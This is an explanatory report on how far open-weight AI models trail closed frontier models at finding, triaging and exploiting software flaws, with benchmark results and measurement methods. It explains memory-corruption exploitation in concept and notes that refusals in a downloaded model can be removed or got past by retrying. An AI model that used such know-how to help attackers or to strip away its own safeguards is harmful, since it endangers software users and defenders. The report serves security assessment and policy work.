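# How far open-weight AI models trail frontier models at each stage of a cyberattack

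## The stages of an AI-assisted attack and the open-weight lag

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer publishes its parameters, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and users can reach it only through the developer's interface. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the cyber abilities of leading models since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the strongest have consistently been closed, and its mid-2026 estimate puts the best open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind. While that gap lasts, defenders with access to a leading closed model can search their own software for flaws using a tool that attackers cannot simply download.

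Breaking into a computer system involves several kinds of work, and a model can be good at one and poor at another. Stanislav Fort of the security company AISLE makes this point about defensive work in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. He separates scanning a large body of code, spotting a flaw in it, triage, patching and exploit construction, and argues that ability at these tasks does not rise evenly with a model's size or price. AISLE runs a system that draws on many models, so it has a commercial stake in that view. An attacker's work falls into four stages: discovery, triage, exploit development and intrusion.

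### One bug, from discovery to triage

Suppose a company's file server begins each connection by reading a user name from the network. The programmer set aside a 64-byte buffer for the name. Each message includes its length, and the program copies that many bytes into the buffer without checking that they fit. Ordinary names are short, so nothing goes wrong for years, but a 200-byte name would overwrite the 136 bytes of memory after the buffer.

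Programmers call this memory corruption, which means that a program writes data outside the memory meant for it and damages something else. C and C++, the languages used for most operating systems and browsers, leave it to the programmer to prevent this. Real cases look much like the invented one. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw that sat for 17 years in FreeBSD, an operating system used on servers. The code had room for 96 bytes of a network message but accepted up to 400.

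Discovery starts from a program's source code, or from the compiled program if the source is secret, and ends with a suspected flaw, ideally with a proof of concept, which here would be the 200-byte message that crashes the server. Before AI, security researchers did this by reading code and by running fuzzers, tools that feed a program millions of random inputs and record which ones crash it. A fuzzer that happened to vary the length of the name would catch the invented bug. A language model can also find it by reading the code. In the harness that Carlini and colleagues used at Anthropic, the model first scored every file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain a flaw. Code that handles raw data from the internet could be rated 5. Separate copies of the model then each took one file, guessed what might be wrong, and ran the program to test the guess.

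A search like this produces many reports, some of them mistaken and many of them trivial. Triage narrows them to a short list. For the file server, someone has to establish whether a stranger can send the name before logging in, what lies beyond the 64 bytes, and whether anyone still runs the affected version. Maintainers and corporate security teams traditionally did this by hand. Attackers need to answer the same questions to avoid wasting time on useless bugs.

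AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops a program when it detects an access outside the permitted memory, can confirm that a reported memory bug is real. It is harder to tell whether an attacker could exploit the bug. Anthropic's model found a genuine 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, but the flaw let an attacker write only a few bytes out of bounds. Carlini and colleagues judged that it would be hard to turn into a working attack. They also sent their most severe findings to professional human triagers before telling the maintainers.

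### From a crash to control

Exploit development turns a confirmed bug into an attack that works on a real machine with its defences switched on. This is a different skill from finding the bug, as the user-name overflow shows. When one part of a program finishes, the processor reads the address where it should continue from the stack, the same region of memory that holds short-lived buffers such as the one for the user name. A 200-byte name made of random letters overwrites that address with nonsense, so the processor jumps to a place where there is no code and the operating system shuts the program down. An attacker who chose the bytes carefully could instead send the processor somewhere useful, which would be most of the job on a machine without defences.

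Modern systems put several obstacles in the way:

- A stack check places a secret value between the buffer and the return address. An overflow that runs from one to the other changes the value, and the program halts before it uses the damaged address.
- Randomised memory layout moves code and data to new addresses at each start, so an attacker who can overwrite the return address does not know what to put there.
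- Memory protection stops the processor from running data as code, which rules out simply sending a program inside the message.
- A sandbox confines a program to a few permitted files and operations. Control of the program is then still some way from control of the machine.

With all of these in place, the oversized name still crashes the file server. An attacker could repeat the crash to keep the service offline, but would not gain access to the files.

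Getting further usually means combining exploit primitives, the limited capabilities that individual bugs provide. A bug that allows writing to memory is of little use to an attacker who doesn't know the memory layout, but a second bug that allows reading memory can reveal it, and the two together may be enough. Carlini and colleagues report nearly a dozen cases in which their model chained two to four flaws to take over a Linux machine, starting with an ordinary user's access. The model also found many Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had not turned any of the memory-writing ones into a working exploit, because the system's layered defences prevented it.

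The FreeBSD bug shows how much exploitability depends on the particular system. The compiler had been set to protect only buffers of text characters, and this one held integers, so there was no stack check to block the attack. A person reading the source code might have expected a check and dismissed the bug. FreeBSD also did not randomise the location of its core code. Carlini and colleagues only learned that the flaw was exploitable when their model tried to exploit it, which means that triage sometimes cannot finish until exploit development has begun.

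Before AI, a small number of specialists wrote exploits of this kind, and the work was slow. Expert penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their own systems, told Anthropic that some of the exploits its model wrote in hours would have taken them weeks. Attackers without such skills could buy tools or access instead. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* describes an underground economy in which marketplaces sell cyber-weapons and access brokers sell entry to networks that someone has already penetrated.

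The finished exploit gives the attacker control of one file server. In the intrusion stage, the attacker works from that server towards a goal, such as stealing customer records or locking the network for ransom. This involves mapping the network, collecting passwords and moving from machine to machine, often without needing another memory bug. Criminal groups, state hacking units and penetration testers working with the owner's permission did this work by hand. AISI tests models on simulated networks called cyber ranges, and one of these simulates an attack on a corporate network with 32 steps across about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

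### Why publication cannot be undone

The developer of a closed model can watch how people use it, block requests, ban users, repair safeguards that fail and withdraw the model. Anthropic built all of these measures except withdrawal into its June 2026 launch of two versions of one model. The public version, Claude Fable 5, has classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests for offensive cyber work and pass them to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 lacks some of those safeguards, and Anthropic at first limited it to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The company later suspended access to both versions. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page records that it restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations once export controls had ended.

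None of these measures works on a copy on somebody else's computer. Before publishing a model, a developer can train it to refuse harmful requests, but AISI notes that people with the weights can often reverse such training easily. Users can also pass copies on. The Chinese company Z.ai announced its GLM-5.3 model on 14 August 2026 and held the weights back for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, while selected security partners used the model in controlled settings. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai acknowledged it would have no control over how people modified or used the model after releasing the weights. The *GLM-5.3* page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, has since shown 442,064 downloads. Some of those will be repeat downloads by the same users, but no developer could recall that many copies.

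The same permanence helps honest users, who can run an open-weight model privately, adapt it, and rely on it not to change or disappear. Defenders benefit too. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, to investigate a breach it had suffered, after guardrails stopped US frontier models from helping.

### Defenders first

In a staged release, a developer initially gives a new model only to trusted defenders so that they can use it before an equally capable open-weight model appears. The developer assumes that attackers will have something similar before long.

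The main example began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not make the model generally available. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) lists eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, that would use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain such software also received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It said it was doing this because similar capabilities would soon spread, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely. Many partners had a head start of several weeks before the announcement because they were already using the model.

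*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model could find complex flaws, but that Anthropic was most concerned about exploit development, meaning the model's ability to turn flaws into primitives and then join the primitives into complete attacks.

A developer that stages a release does not control how long the advantage lasts. Within a month, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had come close to Mythos Preview in AISI's tests, and Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the promised head start was shrinking faster than expected. GPT-5.5 is a closed model, so OpenAI can still restrict what people do with it. The advantage will shrink further when someone publishes weights of equal ability, because their use can't be restricted in the same way. Glasswing's members moved in October 2026 to a broader Anthropic programme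 with three levels of access for security professionals.

### The models and their dates

Seven models recur in the evidence. An open-weight model can be announced on one day and have its weights published on another, and only publication puts it beyond its developer's control. DeepSeek announced V4-Pro and published its weights at the same time, according to Willison's *DeepSeek V4* (2026). Moonshot AI published Kimi K3's weights eleven days after announcing the model. The announcement date comes from the Beijing government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026), and the publication date from Lv's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (2026). For GLM-5.2, Sivesind's *Alert* (2026) gives a release date of 13 June, while *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, dates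 the open-weight release to 16 June. Among the closed models, the date for Opus 4.6 comes from Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.6* and the date for Mythos 5 from Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Announced (2026) | Weights published (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 5 February | Closed |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7 April | Closed, restricted access |
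| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 24 April | 24 April |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 9 June | Closed, restricted access |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 13 June | 16 June |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 16 July | 27 July |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 14 August | Planned for about 28 August |

"V4-Pro" here means the April version. According to *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)* (Willison, 2026), DeepSeek released a revised version in mid-August, first as a service and then as weights. Anthropic has since followed Mythos 5 with versions 5.1 and 5.2, which are also available only to vetted organisations.

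### Which lag sets the defenders' advantage

The stage lag is the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach a given level of ability at one stage of an attack. It probably differs between stages. Reuters reported two test scores for the open-weight model GLM-5.3 at its launch (Baptista and Chen, 2026). On CyberGym, where a model must identify flaws in code and confirm that they are real, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, which measures the ability to turn flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. About nine weeks after the launch of Mythos 5, an open-weight model had caught up with it at finding flaws but was still well behind at exploiting them.

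An attacker who has found a weakness must still design an exploit that uses it, as the research group Epoch AI points out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that open-weight models match a closed model at discovery after two months and at exploit development after ten. An attacker who relies entirely on open-weight models must then wait ten months to carry out the whole attack. The average of the two lags, six months, would understate the defenders' head start by four months. The limiting stage would be the one that attackers become able to do last, provided that they cannot avoid it.

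Attackers can often manage without a model that handles the hardest stage. They might buy a finished exploit or start from a flaw that a published fix has already revealed, and a skilled attacker may need a model only for the tedious parts. Saxe doubts that any single task holds most attackers back, and expects the larger change to come from private AI agents that help with many tasks at once. If Saxe is right, the damage could begin well before open-weight models catch up at the hardest stage.

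Defenders need time to patch vulnerabilities as well as find them. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities it had found. The remaining fixes still had to be written and installed before the defenders' head start ran out.

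## How the lag is measured, and why one figure hides the stages

As a formula, the stage lag is

L(s, q) = T_open(s, q) − T_closed(s, q)

where s is a stage of the attack and q is a level of ability at that stage, such as solving half the tasks in a fixed test. T_open and T_closed are the dates when the first model of each kind reached that level. If a closed model first solved half of an exploit-development test on 1 March and an open-weight model first did so on 1 August, the lag at that stage and level is five months.

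Two levels of the same stage can have different lags. Closed models sometimes improve slowly for months and then jump, and open-weight models may reach the pre-jump level long before they reach the new one. If no open-weight model has reached a level yet, the lag is at least the time since a closed model first reached it.

Researchers usually measure the lag by starting from an open-weight release and looking backwards. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well to when each major open-weight model's weights became public. It uses scores from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which measures general ability rather than cyber skill. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released on 4 November 2026, matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was then 64 days old. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American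 open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights were released on 1 December.

### Gaps in scores and gaps in time

Measuring the lag requires dates, because a gap in points can't be converted into months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) puts GLM-5.2 at 51 on a related general index in June 2026, nine points below Claude Fable 5. A closed model, GPT-5.4, had reached GLM-5.2's level 3.4 months earlier. Fable 5 had been out for about a week when Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights. If Anthropic had launched Fable 5 a month later, the gap in points would have been smaller, but the lag would still have been 3.4 months.

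Cyber scores have moved just as unevenly. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, list results on Epoch AI's Cyber ECI, an index that combines many security tests. GPT-5.4 scored 157 in March 2026, and Mythos Preview scored 165 in April. If GPT-5.4 was the first closed model to reach 157, an open-weight model with that score on the day after Mythos Preview's announcement would have been eight points behind the leader but at most six weeks behind in time. Progress at the top then slowed, and by late October the best closed models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 171. An open-weight model that reached 165 then would have been only six points behind the leaders but more than six months behind in time.

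Averages over longer periods are steadier, but they don't give a fixed rate for converting points to months either. On the general version of its index, Epoch AI put the average gap at about seven points and three months in October 2025. For the first months of 2026, it was eight points and four months.

A test on which models score near the maximum misleads in the opposite direction, because it hides even a large gap. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview the same tests in the summer of 2026. On one set of advanced high-school mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Mythos Preview 99.5%, and on another GLM-5.2 was slightly ahead. But on a test of rewriting command-line programs in a different programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview 80.1%.

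GLM-5.3's CyberGym result at launch is also weak evidence that it had really caught up with Mythos 5. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) described the model as narrowly beating Mythos 5, but Epoch AI suspects that the test is essentially saturated, meaning that models already score about as high as its design allows. A better model might therefore have had little room to score higher. About 5% of the test's flaw descriptions are too vague to act on. The instructions also don't make clear that only a crash caused by the described flaw counts, and frontier models can crash the program in some way more than 95% of the time.

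### Matching release dates

In its July 2026 study, AISI looked backwards from open-weight releases, using tests of offensive skill. It gave each model 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. Each attempt had a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI grades the tasks by the experience a person would need. Of the 70, 18 suit someone technical who is new to security, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years in the field, and 8 an expert with more than ten.

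GLM-5.2 succeeded about as often as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI's overall range is 4 to 7 months, and the upper end comes from a simulated network attack in which GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5. The gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured in internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

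GLM-5.2 matched the two older models at all four levels of difficulty. This matters because models of different ability could all score near the maximum on a test of mostly easy tasks, and so appear equal. The expert-level result is less certain because that level has so few tasks that each is worth 12.5 percentage points.

The method needs no statistical model, but its precision is limited by the time between closed-model releases. An open-weight model that falls between Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, for example, could plausibly be paired with either, and the choice would change the estimated lag by more than two months.

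The 70 tasks also span several stages of an attack. They include finding and exploiting flaws, working out what a compiled program does, attacking websites and breaking cryptography. AISI's published comparison divides them by difficulty rather than by skill, so the four-month lag is for all these tasks combined. The lag could be shorter in discovery and longer in exploit development. AISI also cautions that the result does not predict how soon open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

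### Item response theory

CAISI instead pools the results of several tests using item response theory, a method first developed for human exams. The method estimates the difficulty of each question together with the ability of each student, so an examiner can compare students who took different exams.

In CAISI's version, a model has an ability θ and a task has a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

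p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. A computer then searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the recorded successes and failures. This is the simplest form of the theory because it distinguishes tasks only by difficulty.

The formula is easier to read in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, which work out at e^(θ − δ). CAISI reports abilities on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving any task by ten. Chess ratings use the same convention. What 400 points does to a success rate depends on where the weaker model starts:

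| Weaker model's success rate | Success rate 400 points higher | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | 43 percentage points |
| 50% | 91% | 41 percentage points |
| 90% | 99% | 9 percentage points |
| 99% | 99.9% | 0.9 percentage points |

The difference in ability is the same in every row, but in the last row the resulting difference in scores would be too small to distinguish from noise in most tests. This is why the high-school mathematics problems could not separate GLM-5.2 from Mythos Preview.

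CAISI combined four public benchmarks into its cyber scale: CTF-Archive, ExploitBench, and two older tests, Cybench and CVE-Bench. CTF-Archive is a collection of 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges, in which a contestant breaks into a deliberately weak system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. GLM-5.2 scored about the same as Opus 4.6, so CAISI estimates a lag of four months, the same as AISI's estimate for short tasks. This agreement makes the estimate somewhat more credible because the two institutes used largely different tasks.

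CAISI fitted a separate scale for overall ability, on which GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, a model about six months older. The index that yaroslavvb used had put GLM-5.2 3.4 months behind on general ability. Changing the tests thus changed the estimated lag by more than two months.

### Epoch AI's Cyber ECI

Epoch AI's index uses a slightly richer formula, described in its *Methodology*, that gives each test a slope as well as a difficulty. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as models pass that difficulty. The tests WeirdML and ARC-AGI are equally difficult but have different slopes, so a model that improves from 140 to 150 on the index should gain about 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI. The index's units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

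The general index contains almost no security tests. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the organisation added 34 cyber benchmarks to build the Cyber ECI. An earlier version, from June 2026, drew on about fifteen suites of tests, some of which Epoch AI split into several benchmarks. They fall into these groups:

| What a model must do | Test suites |
|---|---|
| Solve capture-the-flag puzzles, which mix finding a weakness with exploiting it | AISI's challenges, Cybench, InterCode-CTF, OpenAI's challenges |
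| Attack web applications, or the programs that control cryptocurrency | CVE-Bench, XBOW-Web, SCONE-Bench |
| Crash a program, given a description of its flaw | CyberGym |
| Build a working exploit from a known flaw | ExploitBench, ExploitGym |
| Carry out an attack with many steps | AISI's cyber ranges, OpenAI's cyber ranges, CyScenarioBench |
| Write system commands or rules for detecting attackers | NL2Bash, CTI-REALM |

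Epoch AI says the collection mostly measures how well models construct exploits. None of the suites tests triage alone, and in June Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code. An index built from these tests therefore provides a good deal of information about exploitation but very little about discovery.

In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranked GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model on the index, with a score of 160. That is above the 157 that GPT-5.4 reached in March but below the 162 and 165 that the closed models GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview reached in April.

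Judging by the dates, the count of six to seven months seems to run to October, when Epoch AI published the comparison. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model's weights had been available since late August, two weeks after the announcement. Mythos Preview had passed 160 by 7 April, so the formula at the start of this section gives a lag of a little under five months at that level. Raschka's figures for Kimi K3.1 Pro also increase when the count runs to a later date. The model was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind on 3 December.

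Counting the lag to an open-weight model's release date measures how long open-weight developers took to catch up. If the lag is counted to the present, it measures how long ago frontier models first reached the level of the best open-weight model, so it keeps growing until someone releases a better one. Epoch AI counted to the present, while AISI and CAISI counted to the release date, so Epoch AI's larger number is not evidence that the gap widened after July.

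The lag was longer at a slightly higher level. GLM-5.3, which scored below Mythos Preview's 165, still led the open-weight models in late October, so the lag at that level already exceeded six months. Yet in September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models similarly capable to Mythos Preview had arrived. They asked whether a model could build sophisticated end-to-end exploits on its own, and found that GLM-5.3 could. This is compatible with GLM-5.3's lower score, since two models can both build such exploits while one succeeds far more often. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the disagreement is mainly about which level to use.

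The index is quite uncertain. Epoch AI needs only two cyber benchmarks to score a model, and Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores are based on few tests. In June, Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI also scales each specialised index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one, so the Cyber ECI can't show whether models have improved faster at cyber work than at other things. The scaling doesn't affect the lag, because it doesn't change the order in which models reached a given score.

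### What pooling assumes

CAISI and Epoch AI both assume that a single underlying ability explains how well a model does on all the tests in the pool. If that were exactly true, one lag figure would be enough for every stage, because a model that had caught up at one stage would have caught up at all of them.

A hypothetical example shows how a single lag figure can hide differences between stages. Suppose a cyber test has 100 discovery tasks and 100 exploit-development tasks. A closed model released in January solves 50 of each. An open-weight model released in June solves 80 discovery tasks but only 20 exploit-development tasks. In CAISI's form of item response theory, models that attempt the same tasks and solve the same number receive the same ability score, whichever tasks they solved. Both models solved 100, so the pooled lag is five months. Suppose also that closed models first solved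 80 discovery tasks in May, and first solved 20 exploit-development tasks in June of the previous year. The lag is then one month for discovery and twelve months for exploit development.

The result also depends on the mix of tasks. The same open-weight model would look much stronger if the test had 300 discovery tasks and 100 exploit-development tasks.

Real results don't fully fit the assumption of a single ability. On CTF-Archive, CAISI measured 70.5% for GPT-5.5 and 65.6% for Mythos Preview, a difference small enough to be due to chance. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview was far ahead. If a single ability determined both scores, Mythos Preview should have had a visible lead on both tests, since neither model was near the ceiling of either one. The lag also varies across other skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture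 assembly, compared with four months on the general index.

The case for pooling is that benchmark scores tend to rise and fall together, even across subjects that seem unrelated. One possible explanation in Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* is that companies make sure each new model improves in many areas, through largely separate work on each. If so, the correlation comes from developers' priorities, and a developer with different priorities could produce a model that is strong at one stage of an attack and weak at another. Epoch AI acknowledges that highly specialised models may score low on its general index despite being very capable in their own field.

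Pooling the stages also reduces noise. Separate figures for each stage would be noisier, and a lag based on a handful of hard tasks can easily be wrong by months. ExploitBench covers only 41 vulnerabilities. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes a similar trade-off within a single test. Questions of equal difficulty measure a narrow range of ability well, and spreading them over many difficulties widens that range but leaves few questions at each level.

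Sometimes a pooled score measures only one stage. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed Kimi K3 on the same chart as other models but estimated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, and so gave it a wider margin of error. If Kimi K3 was unusually weak at exploit development, it would look weak at everything on the chart, and the wider margin would not correct this error.

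### Sources of error

**Prompts and harnesses.** Every estimate depends on how hard the testers tried to get the best out of each model, which researchers call elicitation. CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai for GLM-5.2's mathematics tests and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. AISI made no model-specific adjustments in its cyber tests, and thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models as a result. Results also depend on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and checks its work. CAISI ran its agent tests with a simple general-purpose harness, which keeps the comparison consistent but may suit some models better than others. A determined attacker would adapt the harness to the model.

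A model that reaches its token limit fails a task it might have solved with a higher limit. To check for this, AISI repeated the comparison on its full set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per task, twenty times the original limit for an attempt. GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro still matched the same closed models. Models given the same token limit can still differ widely in cost. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task at list prices and V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker could therefore run V4-Pro more than 40 times for the price of one attempt with Opus 4.5, so the practical lag may be smaller than the measured one for attackers who are short of money rather than time.

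CAISI tested the closed models with their external filters switched off, so that refusals would not lower their scores. The results show what those models can do, which is the right comparison for defenders with trusted access, but they overstate what an attacker could get from the public versions. Refusals can also lower an open-weight model's score, although attackers can remove them from a downloaded copy. They hardly mattered in AISI's tests, because V4-Pro refused tasks only occasionally and a few repeat attempts got past the refusal.

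**Public benchmarks and poor hosting.** Developers can tune models to do well on public benchmarks, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that open-weight developers do so more aggressively. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that the public ones underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. In programming, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own private test, although Z.ai had ranked it above Opus 4.7 on standard coding benchmarks. *How far behind are open models* also notes that outside companies sometimes host open-weight models badly, which lowers their scores and makes the gap look larger. CAISI avoided this problem by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers and first reproducing two of Z.ai's published results.

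**Versions and dates.** Developers often have a model working internally before they announce it. Epoch AI found that an early internal version of Mythos Preview was close to GPT-5.5, while the version released to partners in April was much stronger. Some published comparisons had used the early version. Raschka notes that companies may have reached a given score sooner with private models, which would make their technical lead longer than public dates suggest. Using the announcement date instead of the date the weights were published would shorten GLM-5.3's lag by two weeks. Two weeks is a small part of a five-month lag, but more than a fifth of the 64 days measured for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

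A defender's head start from a private model begins only when the developer gives that defender access. The Glasswing partners with early access therefore had a longer head start than a count from 7 April would show, and organisations that got access later had a shorter one.

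## Finding bugs

Finding a bug involves choosing where to look in a large codebase and then recognising the flaw once the right code is in view, and these two tasks differ greatly in difficulty. The kernel, or core, of the FreeBSD operating system has roughly 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines of code. The 17-year-old overflow that Claude Mythos Preview found there is in a single function.

Weak models do much better at recognizing a bug in a function they are given. A single function is short, so most of the relevant code is close together, and textbooks have described mistakes such as copying data without checking its length for decades. Asking a model about vulnerabilities in one function also hints that there is something to find, whereas almost every file in a real search is sound.

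Suppose, for illustration, that a model recognises 90% of real flaws and wrongly flags 2% of sound files. It would do very well if tested only on the vulnerable file, but across all 35,000 files it would probably report the real flaw along with about 700 false ones. Finding a bug also requires facts that the function may not contain, such as whether an attacker controls the length field or whether code in another file has already checked it.

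### Recognition in isolated code

In April 2026, days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, AISLE tested whether much smaller models could recognise the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. It gave eight small or cheap models, most of them open-weight, the vulnerable function from FreeBSD and asked them to assess it. It also told them that the function handled credentials from the network and that the length came from the incoming message. Each model replied once, without tools or any way to run the code.

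All eight found the overflow and rated it severe or critical, but most also reported a flaw when AISLE later showed them the corrected function. The smallest, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20b, uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens. Seven models calculated that the buffer had 96 bytes free. DeepSeek R1 calculated 88, which Fort considers more precise because it matches the memory layout in the published account of the exploit.

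The same models differed sharply on a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a related operating system. The flaw is in the code for selective acknowledgement (SACK), which lets a computer report which parts of a data stream have arrived. The code identifies the parts by numbers that eventually wrap round to zero, like a car's odometer. OpenBSD did not fully check the numbers it received, and its way of comparing them could give contradictory answers when they were very far apart. This led it to try to write through an empty pointer, which crashes the system. Spotting the flaw requires following the arithmetic through several steps, none of which looks dangerous alone.

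Fort graded the answers from A+ to F. GPT-OSS-120b, a larger OpenAI model that uses 5.1 billion parameters at a time, recovered the whole chain and proposed essentially the same fix that OpenBSD had adopted. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 recovered most of the chain and received an A−. DeepSeek R1 considered the wraparound but dismissed it, and received a B−. Alibaba's Qwen3 32B had given the FreeBSD bug a perfect severity score, but it declared the OpenBSD code secure and received an F.

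The models earned their good grades with help from AISLE's prompt, which told them to consider how the comparisons behave when the numbers wrap round, the central insight. Fort says the tests show what models can recognise after a well-designed system has isolated the relevant code, not that an open-weight model could find either flaw by itself.

### Whole files and single functions

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) argues that isolating the code and describing the flaw had removed the hard part. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, asked five models to find the same two bugs, first in the whole file and then in the single function. Three were leading closed models of the time, and Semgrep classed the other two, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus, as open-source. Each model had eight attempts at each version of the task.

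The table counts the runs, out of eight, in which a model's main finding was the right flaw, at least in part.

| Model | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, one function | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, one function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6-plus | 0 | 7 | 1 | 8 |

When given the whole file, no model fully described either flaw. Opus 4.6 mentioned the right FreeBSD function in seven runs, but only after reporting a different bug. Qwen 3.6-plus mentioned the right OpenBSD function in all eight runs, usually as a secondary finding.

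Semgrep writes in its summary that no model reliably found the correct flaw, even in the single function. This understates its own FreeBSD results, in which the three closed models identified the function and the nature of the bug in all 24 runs. No FreeBSD response earned full marks, which required giving the size of the overflow or naming the limit that produced it.

DeepSeek R1 is not in the table because Semgrep's text and detailed scores give different results for it on the FreeBSD function. It did poorly in both, and three of its eight answers were empty. In AISLE's test, DeepSeek R1 found the same overflow every time. The extra context in AISLE's prompt is a likely reason for the difference, though the two companies may also have used different versions of the model.

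These results support Semgrep's objection that finding a flaw in a file is much harder than recognising it in a function. They provide little evidence about whether open-weight models lag, because the closed models also failed on the whole files. Mythos Preview found both bugs, unlike every other model in the test, but the comparison is uneven. Eight runs with a simple prompt are a much smaller effort than Anthropic's search, which cost tens of thousands of dollars.

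### Scanning everything

AISLE responded by scanning every file instead of choosing where to look. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a scanner that sends each file in a codebase to a cheap model, which first writes a briefing on what the file does and where outside data enters. In a second request, the model looks for bugs using that briefing and examples of common memory errors in C and C++. In further rounds, the model challenges each reported bug and can search the rest of the code for evidence, but the scanner never runs the program.

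Fort first tried the scanner on the 1,653-line FreeBSD file that contained the known overflow, with three runs per model. GPT-OSS-120b and the closed GPT-5.4 reported the flaw in all three runs, GPT-OSS-20b in two and Qwen3 32B in one. In Semgrep's test on the same file, GPT-5.4 had made the flaw its main finding in only two of eight runs. The scoring differed, since AISLE's scanner can report several bugs and Semgrep judged the main one, but the briefing and the specialised prompts probably helped too.

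The more informative test was the full kernel, where nobody knew what the scanner would find. The scan took ten hours and left hundreds of reports after the automatic checks. AISLE ranked these by confidence and used coding assistants to review the top 30 to 40 more deeply. It then sent several to FreeBSD's maintainers:

- Two bugs were in the same network code as the Mythos Preview overflow. One was a missing fix from 2017, and the other was a timing error that could cause a write outside the permitted memory. AISLE lists both as confirmed, and its account of the exchange shows FreeBSD's maintainer for that code, Rick Macklem, confirming the missing fix and preparing to commit it.
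- Another was a memory error about 26 years old in networking code. AISLE wrote an input that triggered it under AddressSanitizer, the memory-checking tool. FreeBSD's security team acknowledged the report and began investigating, but had not yet settled how serious the error was.

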